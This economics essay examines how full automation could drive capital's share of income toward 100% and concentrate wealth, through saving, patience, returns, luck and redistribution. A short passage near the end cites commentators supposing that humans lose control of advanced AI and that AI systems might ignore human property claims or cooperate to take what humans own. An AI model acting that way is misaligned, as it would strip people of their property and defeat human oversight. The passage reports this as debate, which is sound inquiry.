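Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty will probably be right about the future. They define "full automation" as a state in which capital is abundant and machines can produce everything people value, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, but nobody would need them to. Additional machines would stay useful, and the share of income going to machine owners would approach 100%.

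Income would then be about as unequal as the ownership of capital. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, so full automation would raise the income Gini to about 0.75 if everyone held the same mix of assets.

But people hold different assets. Houses make up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making robots or computers. Company shares are more likely to gain, but 42% of Americans owned none in 2022. The richest 1% of households own 54% of all publicly traded shares held by households, the next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6% and the bottom half own 1%. On average, a household in the top 1% owns 2,700 times as much stock as one in the bottom half. These figures imply a Gini coefficient of 0.90, and the true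 number must be higher because ownership is also unequal within each group. Ownership of start-ups is even more concentrated.

According to Trammell and Patel, inequality would stop rising if, after the transition, everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same share of their income and earned the same return. Income inequality would then settle at a Gini coefficient of, say, 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But they expect the rich to save more and earn higher returns than everyone else, in which case inequality would keep growing, and they see a global progressive tax on capital as essentially the only remedy.

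The 0.95 is an illustration, not an estimate, and it leaves out what people could save from their wages right after the transition. In the constant-wage example, even a follower who starts with nothing ends up with about a seventeenth of the leader's wealth.

Full automation would also make it harder for poor countries to catch up. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had many workers with little equipment, so importing machines and know-how quickly made those workers more productive. If machines could run without workers, a large labor force would not be much of an advantage. To a first approximation, countries' incomes per person would stay proportional to the capital per person they started with. Countries rich in natural resources might do better, but resources account for only about 5% of world income.

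The other kind of catch-up is between generations. Today young people invest part of their wages, and by the time they retire, their capital has raised the wages of the next generation. In Stiglitz's economy, people who start late also catch up, but in the constant-wage example they end up much worse off. Someone who enters the economy with nothing in year 20, when the leader already owns 388, will end up with about 1/625 of the leader's wealth, and someone who enters in year 40 will end up with about 1/23,000. The ratio between any two people stays bounded, but each new generation without an inheritance starts further behind, so across generations the ratio has no limit.

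By the same logic, a family that spent its fortune could hardly ever rebuild it. Trammell and Patel therefore expect inheritances to matter much more, and parents to pass on more of their wealth while still alive.

### Does capital's share rise to 100%?

Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, replied in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026) that Trammell and Patel jump from easy substitution to an extreme case. He accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income, but argues that the share could go from 30% to 70% and stop there.

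He sees two ways for labor's share to reach zero. In the first, machines become perfect substitutes for people, so humans have no comparative advantage in anything and their work becomes worthless. In the second, people still earn something, but capital grows without limit and its income becomes far larger than their wages. An elasticity of substitution above 1 doesn't guarantee either outcome.

Perfect substitution has a weaker effect than Albrecht suggests. In the constant-wage example, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and both people keep earning 0.2 a year. Labor's share goes to zero there only because capital keeps growing, so the result depends on whether capital would grow without limit.

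Savers add to the capital stock only if a new machine earns enough to cover its loss of value, plus a few percent a year to compensate its owner for waiting. Albrecht calls this sum the hurdle. Capital grows without limit only if the return on new capital stays above the hurdle no matter how much capital there already is, so a shortage of land or energy could eventually be enough to stop the growth.

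He distinguishes three cases. In the historical case, returns fall quickly as capital accumulates, and capital's share stays around 30 to 40%. In the middle case, substitution is easy and capital's share rises, but returns still eventually fall below the hurdle. Returns stay above the hurdle forever only in the extreme case.

In a small model where the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 2, yearly output per worker is (½√k + ½)², where k is capital per worker. One more unit of capital adds 0.25 + 0.25/√k to yearly output. This gain shrinks as k rises but never falls below 0.25.

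| Hurdle | Capital per worker when growth stops | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 9.8 | 76% |
| 26% | 625 | 96% |
| 25% or less | never stops | tends to 100% |

Albrecht is right, then, that easy substitution alone doesn't produce the extreme case. But the table also shows that capital can receive nearly all income even if accumulation eventually stops. At a hurdle of 26%, accumulation stops and workers receive 4% of income.

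His other main argument is that rapid progress raises the return that capital must earn to be worth investing in. A graphics chip loses value partly because it wears out, but mostly because next year's chip is better. If wear and obsolescence together reduce its value by 30% a year and savers want 3% for waiting, capital must earn 33% a year. Trammell and Patel themselves cite a 30% depreciation rate for such chips.

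Obsolescence differs from wear, however, because it usually means replacements have become cheaper or better. Suppose a $100 robot earns $50 a year, and next year an identical one costs $75. The owner has lost $25, but $100 of new savings now buys one and a third robots, which earn $67 a year if the rental price of a robot doesn't fall. Albrecht grants that robots building robots would make investment cheaper, which lowers the hurdle. He leaves open which effect would be larger.

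In Korinek and Suh's scenario, each dollar of machines produces 50 cents a year, well above the 33-cent hurdle. But people there reinvest only 28 of the 50 cents, which would not replace the 30 cents of value lost each year at this depreciation rate, so the capital stock would shrink. It would grow only if people saved more than 60% of output. People who require only a 3% return to delay consumption would save that much, because they would earn 20% after depreciation.

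Albrecht's reply does not refute Trammell and Patel's conditional conclusion, but it weakens the case for their confidence that the condition will hold. They explore what follows if growth becomes capital-driven, rather than deriving unlimited accumulation from an elasticity above 1. They state in a note that such growth requires capital to be able to grow exponentially on its own, even after depreciation. Albrecht's condition is slightly stricter because it adds the few percent for waiting. Trammell and Patel say it is "hard to deny" that a world of capital-driven growth is coming, but they do not estimate how much a fully automated economy would produce per dollar of capital, or how quickly that capital would lose its value.

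In the middle case, the wealth gap can still shrink if everyone saves the same share of income. With labor's share at 20% and capital losing 30% of its value each year, the formula from Stiglitz's economy implies that the absolute gap closes by 6% a year, faster than in the opening example. But Albrecht assumes that people save until the return just compensates them for waiting. The rich then have no reason to run down their fortunes and the poor have no reason to build one up, so the remaining gap can last.

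### Would people still pay for human work?

If people want some things *because* a human made them, labor could keep a large share of income even if capital grows without limit. Trammell discusses this objection to his own premise in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026).

He imagines a consumer whose satisfaction is

10·(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human-made ones, such as concerts. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human-made goods only one. Suppose L stays at 1 because the number of people is fixed. When K is also 1, the consumer spends 9% of her budget on human work. When K is 5, she spends 52%, and when K is 10, 99%. She has so many machine-made goods by then that even a mild taste for concerts dominates her spending.

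Standard growth models rule this out by assuming that capital goods and consumer goods are made in the same way. If machines build machines but people still want human performers, capital can grow without limit while labor's share rises, a possibility outside Albrecht's three cases. Wages would then outpace the value of capital, and equal savers would again become equally rich.

Trammell doubts that it will happen. The formula assumes a fixed list of machine-made goods, but people invent new ones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that singers would eventually earn most of the country's income, since people can use only so many horses, yurts and cheeses. That prediction would have missed later inventions such as cars and smartphones. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today because competitors kept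 developing alternatives, even though the total supply of soda grew enormously. Human performances also take time to enjoy, and people give up more by spending that time on them as machine-made entertainment improves.

Recent data partly support Trammell. He cites Joachim Hubmer's finding that richer Americans spend more of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labor to make, and that capital goods have become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Both should have raised labor's share of income, but it fell anyway as new technology made capital more useful. Still, the soda market is an imperfect guide to what people want from each other. Trammell concedes that even an enormous effort might never produce a machine that people would rather watch than the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

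If only a few stars earned such incomes, labor's share could stay high without helping most people who are behind. Catching up depends on the wage that a typical poor person can earn.

Wages can rise while labor's share falls. If output doubles and labor's share drops from 60% to 40%, workers' income rises by a third, but capital income triples, going from two thirds of workers' income to one and a half times as much. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, wages are highest at a labor share that depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When labor's actual share is above that level, further automation raises wages, though owners' income may still grow faster, as in the example.

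### From capital's share to the spread of incomes

Growiec and colleagues use a decomposition of variance to trace how a change in capital's share affects inequality. Leaving out AI software as a separate source of income, the variance of the logarithm of people's endowments is

π²·V(capital) + (1 − π)²·V(labor) + 2π·(1 − π)·C,

where π is capital's share, V is the variance of the logarithm of each endowment, and C is the covariance, which is positive if people with more skills also own more capital.

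Suppose V is 4 for capital and 0.25 for labor, and C is 0.5. When capital's share is one third, the total is 0.78. When it is 90%, the total is 3.33, and when it is 100%, the total is 4. Inequality increases about fivefold from the first case to the last, even though nobody's share of the capital changes.

In their full version, AI software has its own term, and they expect its ownership to be even more concentrated than that of capital. The effect on inequality depends on how capable AI becomes. If people remain essential for some tasks, software's share of income rises for a while and then falls toward zero, and inequality returns to roughly where it was before AI. If AI can do every essential task, physical capital such as chips and robots becomes the scarce input. Inequality may temporarily exceed the inequality of capital ownership while software income is high, but it then settles at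 that level.

That level is a ceiling only because Growiec and colleagues assume that the distribution of capital stays constant. The logarithm of zero is also undefined, so this version of the formula leaves out the quarter of Americans who own nothing, for whom a rising capital share is worst.

*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) drops the assumption that ownership stays constant and finds that the shift from labor income to capital income explains little of the historical rise in inequality by itself. In the paper's model, automation increases inequality mainly by raising the return on wealth, which makes large fortunes grow faster.

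Households in this model accumulate wealth until a shock wipes it out, for example because an heir squanders it. Such shocks hit each household with probability p per year. In the long run, the return on wealth r exceeds the rate ρ at which people discount the future by

r − ρ = p·θ·α,

where α is capital's share of income after depreciation and θ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. Automation raises α, and with it the return.

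Between shocks, a household's total wealth, including the value of its future wages, grows at the rate (r − ρ)/θ, which equals p·α. A household avoids the shock for t years with probability e^(−pt), and by then its wealth has multiplied by e^(pαt). Combining the two, the fraction of households with more than M times their starting wealth is

M^(−1/α).

This is a Pareto distribution with exponent 1/α, which is lower when the richest hold more. If α is 0.2, one household in 100,000 has more than ten times its starting wealth. If α rises to 0.5, one in 100 does. The exponent doesn't depend on the probability p, because more frequent shocks also raise the return for households that escape them.

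Higher returns for owners leave less of the gain from automation for workers. In the model, people supply more capital only if the return is permanently higher, so investment grows less than it would if the return always fell back to a fixed level. Automation can therefore hold down wages permanently, especially for workers whose tasks machines take over.

Moll and colleagues then used an extended version of their model, with risky investments, to simulate the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980. The simulated inverse of the Pareto exponent for top incomes rose from 0.54 to 0.65, about 75% of the rise that Piketty and two co-authors had estimated from data. If the whole distribution followed the Pareto formula, the top 1%'s share of income would rise from about 12% to 20%. Automation could therefore have caused most of the change, but this result doesn't prove that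 it did, because Moll and colleagues set the amount of automation to match the fall in labor's share, which may have had other causes.

They also checked whether returns rose as the model predicts. They estimate that investors' overall return on wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, and that the return gap, which also takes the economy's slower growth into account, has widened by 1.5 to 3.5 points. Interest rates on safe government bonds fell over this period, but that doesn't necessarily contradict the model. The rich mostly own businesses and stocks, often partly with borrowed money, so low interest rates can even help them.

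## Differences in saving, patience and rates of return

In Stiglitz's economy, everyone saves the same share of income and earns the same return, and wages gradually make people equally rich. Once all income comes from capital, even a small lasting difference in saving or returns makes the ratio between two fortunes grow without limit.

Suppose two people start with equal fortunes and earn the same return r, after wear and tear. She saves a share s1 of her income and he saves a share s2 of his. Their fortunes grow at the rates s1·r and s2·r, so after t years the relative gap is

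e^(r·(s1 − s2)·t).

If she saves 90% and he saves 80%, after a century she owns 1.6 times as much as he does at a return of 5%, and 7.4 times as much at 20%. In both cases he needs another 12.5 years to reach the level she has then, because the higher return widens the gap but speeds up his growth in the same proportion. In Korinek and Suh's automated economy, where each dollar of machines produces 50 cents a year, a ten-point difference in the share of output that people reinvest would leave one person with about 150 times as much as the other after a century.

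Under this formula, people who save a larger share of their income can overtake those who start richer. Someone who has a tenth of the leader's wealth but saves 90% against the leader's 80% catches up after 115 years at a return of 20%, or after 460 years at 5%. Historically, though, the rich have tended to save more. Piketty argues that this is because they need a smaller share of their income for subsistence. Trammell and Patel doubt that this is the main reason, because saving rates rise with income even among the rich. They add that the reason matters little in the long run, because if almost all income comes from capital, people who persistently save more will eventually be among the richest.

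### When people choose how much to save

Economists usually explain saving by patience. A person with a discount rate of 2% values an experience about 2% less for each year she has to wait for it. If she values spending by its logarithm and earns no wage, her best plan is to spend 2% of her wealth every year, whatever the return r. Her wealth then grows at r − 2%, and the wealth of someone with a discount rate of 4% grows at r − 4%. If they start with equal wealth, the more patient person has 7.4 times as much after a century at any return. At a return of 20%, they save 90% and 80% of their income, as in the first example. At 5%, they save 60% and 20%. A higher return brings their saving rates closer together, so the ratio of their wealth grows no faster.

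This changes if people also differ in how much they dislike uneven consumption over time, which is θ in Moll and colleagues' model. Wealth then grows at the rate (r − ρ)/θ, where r is the return and ρ is the discount rate. Suppose the patient person has ρ = 2% and θ = 2, and the impatient one has ρ = 4% and θ = 1. At a return of 5%, the patient person's wealth grows at 1.5% a year and the impatient person's at 1%. At a return of 20%, the rates are 9% and 16%, so the impatient person pulls ahead because he is more willing to consume little now in order to consume much more later. Their wealth grows at the same rate only if the return is 6%. *On the Impatience Foundations of Long-run Heterogeneity* calls the condition under which two such consumers can both keep growing an "implausible knife-edge".

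The economist Takashi Hayashi explains that with a constant return, people generally end up in two classes. Those whose discount rate is below the return become rich without limit, while the wealth of those whose discount rate is above it falls to zero or to subsistence level. At a return of 20%, almost everyone's wealth would grow, but most of these people would still own an ever smaller share of the total.

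Patience matters more when the return falls as capital accumulates. *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) showed that the most patient household owns all the capital in the long run. Suppose two households have discount rates of 3% and 4%. Both have a reason to save while the return is above 4%. Once it falls below 4%, the less patient household starts spending its capital, while the other keeps accumulating. The return settles at 3%, and by then the less patient household has only its wage.

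Becker assumed that households live forever, have fixed discount rates, and earn wages they can't borrow against. If they could borrow, the less patient household would go into debt until interest payments took up nearly all its wages. A difference of one percentage point in discount rates can therefore lead to complete concentration of wealth instead of the equality in Stiglitz's economy.

But the gap in income stays finite. If both households earn the same wage and labor receives two thirds of all income, the patient household's income is twice the other's. If labor receives only 4%, as in one of the cases based on Albrecht's argument, it is 49 times the other's.

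Complete concentration also depends on the same families staying in the economy forever. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) models an economy where newcomers arrive without wealth. For capital per person to stay constant, people already in the economy must keep accumulating capital, and they do so only if the return stays above their discount rate. If the return also exceeds the discount rate of less patient people, they keep some capital too.

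*Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (Andolfatto and Redekop, 1998) models an economy in which some people die each period and leave their wealth to heirs whose patience is random. Patient people are still richer on average, but no family stays patient long enough to own everything. This limit on inequality would be weaker if children inherited their parents' patience or if people did not die.

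### Which investors survive

An investor can also fall behind by being wrong about the future. Blume and Easley's *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) illustrates this with an example in which either A or B happens each year, and one security pays off if A happens and another if B does. Investors with logarithmic utility divide their savings between the two securities according to how likely they think each outcome is.

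Suppose the true probability of A is 60%, and two investors start with equal wealth. One knows the probability and puts 60% of her savings on A and 40% on B, while the other believes the odds are even and puts 50% on each. If both consume the same share of their wealth, the ratio of her wealth to his rises by 20% each year A happens and falls by 20% each year B happens. After 60 years of A and 40 of B, she has about 7.5 times as much as he does.

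Patience can make up for bad judgment. If he keeps 96% of his wealth each year and she keeps 94%, he finishes slightly ahead despite his mistake. Blume and Easley combine the two effects in a "survival index", which is the logarithm of the discount factor minus a measure of how wrong the investor's beliefs are. In this example, the discount factor is the share of wealth an investor keeps each year. Any investor whose index is below the highest eventually loses almost everything.

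Some of these divergences are slow. An investor who has to estimate one more number than her rival from the same data learns more slowly, but the ratio of her rival's wealth to hers grows only with the square root of time, so it takes 100 times as long to become ten times as large.

Firms can fail this test even if they do what their owners want. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner about firms that maximize the expected value of their dividends. Such a firm pays out all its earnings above a certain reserve, so sooner or later a run of losses bankrupts it. Firms that hold back more money have a chance of surviving forever.

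The Kelly rule, published by John Kelly in 1956, determines how much of one's wealth to risk on a bet. It maximizes the expected growth rate of wealth, which is the same as maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bet on heads pays even money, the rule is to bet 20% of one's wealth on each toss. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, a bettor who follows the rule has 7.5 times her original wealth. Someone who bets 10% has 4.5 times as much, and someone who bets 40% has lost about a fifth. Betting everything on each toss gives the highest average outcome but almost certainly ends in ruin.

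Trammell and Patel use this rule to predict who will own the world's wealth if growth becomes capital-driven. Suppose everyone saves at the same rate and has the same investment opportunities, and at least some people roughly follow the Kelly rule. The probability that these people own at least 99% of everything, or any other share below 100%, then approaches 1 over time. If the rich can also earn higher returns, the people who end up owning nearly everything will come from those who were richest when the transition began. Trammell and Patel recommend that anyone else who wants a sizable share make unusually risky investments, which will probably fail but offer the only hope of catching up.

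Overcoming Bias' *Dreamtime Finance* quotes a finding that when Kelly investors already dominate a market and set its prices, no other strategy grows faster. But they can take a long time to become dominant. In the coin example, the 20% bettor needs about 450 tosses to become ten times as rich as the 10% bettor.

Which investors survive also depends heavily on the assumption of equal saving rates. *A Numerical Study on the Evolution of Portfolio Rules* contrasts an earlier result, that the investor with logarithmic utility drives out everyone else, with one by Alvaro Sandroni, who let investors choose their saving. In his model, everyone with correct beliefs survives. An investor who would find near-zero consumption unbearable cuts her spending early enough to avoid it, so her attitude to risk doesn't ruin her.

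That result requires an economy of limited size. If the economy grows without limit, as in Trammell and Patel's scenario, θ matters again, and Blume and Easley point out that it would matter even without risk. It works as it did for the two savers above, where the person more willing to wait for a richer future pulled ahead. In such an economy, willingness to postpone consumption may therefore matter more than following the Kelly rule.

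Real markets may also fail to select the investors with the best judgment. When people can't trade claims on every possible outcome, optimists can push prices so high that a well-informed investor sensibly consumes more now, and the optimists end up with her share of the wealth.

### Returns that rise with wealth

If the rich earn higher returns *because* they are rich, the ratio can grow faster than exponentially. Suppose the return rises with the logarithm of wealth,

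r = r0 + b·ln(x),

and people reinvest everything. The difference between two people's growth rates is then b·ln(relative gap), which rises as the gap widens. This gives

ln(relative gap after t years) = ln(relative gap at the start) × e^(b·t).

If every tenfold increase in wealth adds two percentage points to the return, b is about 0.0087 and the logarithm of the ratio doubles every 80 years, which means the ratio is squared. The table compares this with a constant two-point difference in returns.

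| Year | Relative gap, constant difference | Relative gap, return rising with wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 80 | 50 | 100 |
| 160 | 245 | 10,000 |
| 240 | 1,215 | 100,000,000 |

For the first few decades, the two paths are hard to tell apart. This is the x·log(x) type of growth that Ord described.

Whether returns keep rising with wealth depends on why the rich earn more. Trammell and Patel mention investments with fixed costs, which can increase inequality much less than returns that keep rising would. Suppose a fee of $50,000 a year raises the return from 3% to 5%, which makes it worth paying for anyone with more than $2.5 million. At 5%, paying the fee every year is equivalent to giving up $1 million at the start, so the wealth ratio between investors who start with $10 million and $3 million rises from 3.3 towards 9/2, or 4.5. Smaller investors can afford the fee once their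 wealth has grown enough, so the ratio between any two investors stays bounded. It grows without limit only if the cost of entry keeps up with the economy, for example because the minimum stake in a promising company grows as fast as its investors' wealth.

Piketty's best-known evidence comes from the endowments of 850 American universities, whose returns he compared after subtracting the cost of managing the money. johnshaplin (2014), a blog that reproduces the passage, gives these averages:

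| Endowment | Return, 1980–2010 | Return, 1990–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Below $100 million | 6.2% | 5.1% |
| Above $1 billion | 8.8% | 7.8% |
| Harvard, Yale and Princeton | 10.2% | 10.0% |

If two endowments reinvest everything, the difference in returns between the top and bottom rows triples the ratio of their sizes over 30 years. Harvard, Yale and Princeton were already the three largest endowments in 1980, so the pattern is not simply a result of sorting funds by their final size, which would put funds that had earned high returns near the top.

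Piketty argues that large funds can hire better managers and choose from more investments. *Do Some University Endowments earn Alpha* (2012) supports only part of this. It attributes the elite endowments' superior returns over 20 years mainly to the types of assets they held, not to picking good managers or buying at the right time. Yale and Princeton, for example, cut their holdings of public stocks from over 60% to less than 10% and raised private equity from below 5% to over 30%, according to *Competition among University Endowments*.

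A smaller university could copy that mix if private equity funds accepted its money and it was willing to take the risk. Fortune's *Endowment returns roar back in 2010* (2011) reported that larger institutions did better than smaller ones in 2010 but had done worse the year before. Part of the extra return may therefore be a reward for holding risky assets that are hard to sell.

Few people invest like Yale, so evidence on individuals is more informative. Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, used 12 years of tax records covering the population of Norway. The standard deviation of individuals' average returns on net worth was 22.1%. Some of this spread may come from people with large debts, for whom a small change in the price of a house can be a large percentage of net worth. But returns differed even within narrow classes of assets,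 and wealthier people tended to earn higher returns.

The differences also lasted. Fagereng and colleagues trace this partly to how much risk people take and the size of their holdings, but also to financial knowledge and entrepreneurial talent. In an earlier version of the paper, they attributed 60% of the variation they could explain to a permanent component specific to each person. This component accounts for most of the link between wealth and returns below the 95th percentile of wealth, while compensation for risk also contributes above that percentile.

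These results suggest that many people are rich because they earn high returns, not the other way round. The formula above assumes that wealth itself causes high returns. If talent causes them, a talented poor person can overtake a rich one, and a family's advantage fades unless the heirs share the talent. In Norway, returns are only mildly correlated across generations.

### Private AI companies and pooled savings

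Advanced AI could make investment returns depend less on talent and more on access to private investments. Trammell and Patel expect individual genius to stop mattering once AI systems make the investment decisions, and new entrepreneurs to stop displacing old fortunes once AI systems start the companies. Large investors would still be able to buy shares in companies that are closed to the public. In 2025, for example, the sultan of Oman could invest directly in the AI company xAI, but an American with an ordinary retirement account could not.

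This matters because much of each year's growth comes from small new firms that expand quickly, usually while they are still private. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% recently. Economists mostly attribute the rise to intangible assets, such as secret technology. Outsiders find these hard to value, and a firm that reveals enough to reassure them may lose its advantage. Large investors can afford to investigate, so they are willing to pay more for a share. Concentration could also lead to more concentration, because firms go public partly to reach more investors and would have little reason to do so if a few people held nearly all the money.

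Small investors have less choice, but this does not by itself mean they will earn lower returns. If large investors compete for the same private companies, they bid up the price of shares until the expected return is no longer exceptional. The public also owns part of these companies indirectly, through listed firms such as Microsoft, which holds a stake in OpenAI. The developers of a new technology usually capture only a small part of its value. For example, most of the growth that railroads made possible went to people who bought and sold goods that had become cheaper to transport. Trammell and Patel acknowledge this, but note that developers still tend to capture more than the average firm.

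AI could even narrow the gap in returns by lowering the fixed cost of advice, so that small investors could get what only the rich could afford before. In the earlier example, cutting the fee from $50,000 to $1,000 would make it worth paying for anyone with more than $50,000. The ratio between the two millionaires would then stay close to 3.3 instead of rising to 4.5. AI could also make secret technology easier to value and small savings easier to combine, which would let a thousand people with $1 million each invest like a billionaire.

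Governments could help narrow the gap in returns by giving banks more freedom to invest deposits, or by making it easier for companies to go public. Trammell and Patel think the gap is unlikely to vanish entirely, and even less likely to reverse so that the poor earn higher returns than the rich. Even if people pooled their savings in a fund, whoever runs it would control the companies it owns, and people who save more would still grow richer relative to everyone else.

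### Will the owners keep what they own?

All of these mechanisms take time. At a return of 20%, the ratio of wealth between the owners who save 90% and 80% takes 35 years to double and 115 years to grow tenfold. Few fortunes have lasted that long without an heir overspending or a large family dividing the money.

If one family has twice as many heirs per generation as another, its wealth per heir falls behind by about 2.3% a year, assuming generations of 30 years. Spending half the fortune once per generation has the same effect. Either one is slightly larger than the 2% a year advantage from saving 90% instead of 80% at a return of 20%, but smaller than the 5% a year advantage in Korinek and Suh's economy.

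Trammell and Patel expect these limits to weaken. Since a family without wages could never recover from a spending spree, founders would have a strong reason to prevent one. They can already set up trusts that limit how quickly their descendants can spend the money, and AI systems might enforce such rules more reliably than human trustees.

Giving a fortune to a foundation doesn't necessarily break it up. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets a year, but one that earns 20% and spends only the minimum still saves 75% of its income, so its wealth grows at 15% a year. An owner who earns the same return and saves 80% grows only slightly faster, at 16%. The gift changes who benefits from the money, but the foundation may itself become one of the largest owners.

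A more basic objection is that today's property rights may not survive the transition. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but he lists several others they leave implicit, including that humans remain the main owners of capital and that property claims hold indefinitely at any scale. He also quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it odd to imagine such powerful AI still under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025. Thompson thinks it more realistic that humans would lose control, and expects that even a path to abundance would considerably change how people think about property. Eliezer Yudkowsky asks why a superintelligent AI would care about claims assigned by human legal systems.

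Humans could lose their position without any expropriation if AI systems were allowed to own property. An AI that doesn't need to consume anything can reinvest all its income. Suppose such systems start with 1% of what humans own, and humans save 80% of their income. If both earn a return of 20%, the AI systems catch up after 115 years and then keep pulling ahead. They would catch up sooner if they also earned higher returns, as Mowshowitz expects. Banning them from owning property would avoid this, but he thinks a ban would make it very hard for them to do business. Others have proposed giving them property so that they have a stake in the legal system. Mowshowitz replies that they might respect each other's property and still cooperate to take what humans own.

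Trammell and Patel hope that people could keep a say in government even if nobody needs their labor, because power can also come from the ability to cause destruction. A reader commenting on their essay objects that a virus threatens humans much more than it threatens a state run by machines. The reader also argues that fast change creates new kinds of capital, and that AI systems would be better informed about which to buy.

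The end of today's property rights could narrow or widen the gap between people. If voters kept control while inequality became extreme, Mowshowitz expects they would redistribute wealth on a massive scale. If a small group kept control instead, he expects it would share some of its wealth but keep its power.

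## Luck, taxes and transfers

Wealth can become unequal by chance as well as through differences in saving and investment skill. Suppose everyone starts with the same wealth, saves the same share of income and faces the same odds, so that only luck decides whose investments do well each year. Let σ be the standard deviation of the effect of one year's luck on the logarithm of wealth. With σ = 0.2, a year that is one standard deviation better than average leaves an investor 22% richer than an average year would.

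Good and bad years partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of log wealth grows with the square root of time. After t years it is σ√t, which is 2 after a century when σ = 0.2. An investor one standard deviation above the median is then e², or about 7.4, times as rich as the median investor.

| Years | Standard deviation of log wealth | One standard deviation above the median | Share of the richest 1% |
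|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 2.7 times the median | 9% |
| 100 | 2 | 7.4 times | 37% |
| 400 | 4 | 55 times | 95% |

Only luck that differs between people has this effect. If everyone owned the same index fund, a crash would shrink all their fortunes by the same percentage, and the ratios between them would stay the same. Halving σ to 0.1 makes the process take four times as long.

Fernholz and Fernholz (2014), in *Instability and Concentration in the Distribution of Wealth*, proved that this process ends with one household owning virtually all the wealth. In their model, households live forever and have the same patience, ability and wages. Each can invest in a safe asset or in a risky one of its own, such as a family business, whose risk it can't share with others. Equal wages don't prevent the concentration, because a household with a secure income invests more of its wealth in the risky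 asset.

When there are two households, the richer one can change, but they spend less and less of the time near equality. With σ = 0.2, the chance that one owns over 1,000 times as much as the other is 1.5% after a century, 44% after a thousand years and 81% after ten thousand.

The proof assumes no redistribution, which Fernholz and Fernholz define as anything that changes large and small fortunes by different percentages. It counts as redistribution, for example, if rich parents pass on 98% of their wealth and poor parents 99%. They present their economy as a benchmark and suggest that only extreme cases, perhaps France before the revolution, came close to it.

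### Fair trades that make one person rich

Random trade can concentrate wealth even if total wealth never grows. In the yard-sale model, two people meet and toss a fair coin for a fraction of the poorer one's wealth, say 20%. The toss represents a trade in which one side pays slightly too much, as happens in most trades, and the stake is limited to what the poorer side can afford.

The bets are fair, but one win and one loss leave the poorer person with 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of what she had. If she remains the poorer one throughout, 25 wins and 25 losses leave her with 36% of her original wealth. Her richer partner stakes the same amount of money, which is a smaller share of his wealth. Under the Kelly rule, neither would bet anything on a fair coin, so she departs from the rule by more than he does.

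With only two people, one eventually ends up with practically everything. Neither person's expected wealth ever changes, and neither can own more than the total, so their fortunes must eventually settle down. But each toss moves 20% of whatever the poorer one has, so their fortunes can settle only when the poorer one has almost nothing. If they start with 100 and 10, the probability that the richer one ends up with practically everything is 10/11.

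The yard-sale model's result depends on its rule for the stakes. Wagner (2025) points out in a master's thesis, *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution*, that some other exchange rules lead to a stable distribution with a Gini coefficient of 0.5, well below that of wealth in real economies. Researchers have chosen these rules somewhat arbitrarily, and the models lack strong empirical support. The yard-sale model shows that fair trade *can* concentrate wealth, but it is not evidence that actual trade does.

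### A flow toward the average

Now suppose that each year everyone gives up a share τ of their wealth, and everyone receives an equal part of the total. A person with wealth x then gains or loses τ·(x̄ − x) a year on top of her investment returns, where x̄ is average wealth. The physicists Bouchaud and Mézard (2000), in *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy*, showed that relative wealth then settles into a stable distribution whose top follows a Pareto distribution with the exponent

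1 + 2τ/σ².

The exponent in the formula depends on how quickly large fortunes shrink relative to the average and how much they fluctuate. For a very rich person, the equal payment is negligible, so she loses a share τ of her wealth each year. Random ups and downs lower the logarithm of her relative wealth by another σ²/2 a year on average, just as a 20% gain followed by a 20% loss leaves less than before. The logarithm therefore drifts down by τ + σ²/2 a year, although luck keeps lifting a few people up. When a quantity drifts down by d a year and fluctuates with variance σ², the upper tail of its long-run distribution thins out exponentially at the rate 2d/σ². Setting d = τ + σ²/2 gives the exponent.

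In *A Model of Economic Mobility and the Distribution of Wealth*, Fernholz (2016) similarly finds that two factors determine inequality in his model. Exposure to individual investment risk raises inequality, and the tendency of fortunes to return toward the average lowers it.

The table uses σ = 0.2 and treats the whole distribution as Pareto. The last column comes from Bouchaud and Mézard's formula for the time it takes most of an initial advantage or disadvantage to fade.

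| τ per year | Pareto exponent | Share of the richest 1% | Years for old differences to fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.25 | 40% | 128 |
| 1% | 1.5 | 22% | 89 |
| 2% | 2 | 10% | 50 |
| 4% | 3 | 5% | 25 |

The model's actual distribution has a different shape below the top, which raises the share of the richest 1% to about 14% when τ is 2% and about 45% when τ is 0.5%.

Any τ above zero is enough to make the distribution stable. The relative gap between two people still has no upper bound, because a long enough run of luck can push it past any number. But the fraction of people above any given multiple of the average stops growing, so extreme ratios remain rare.

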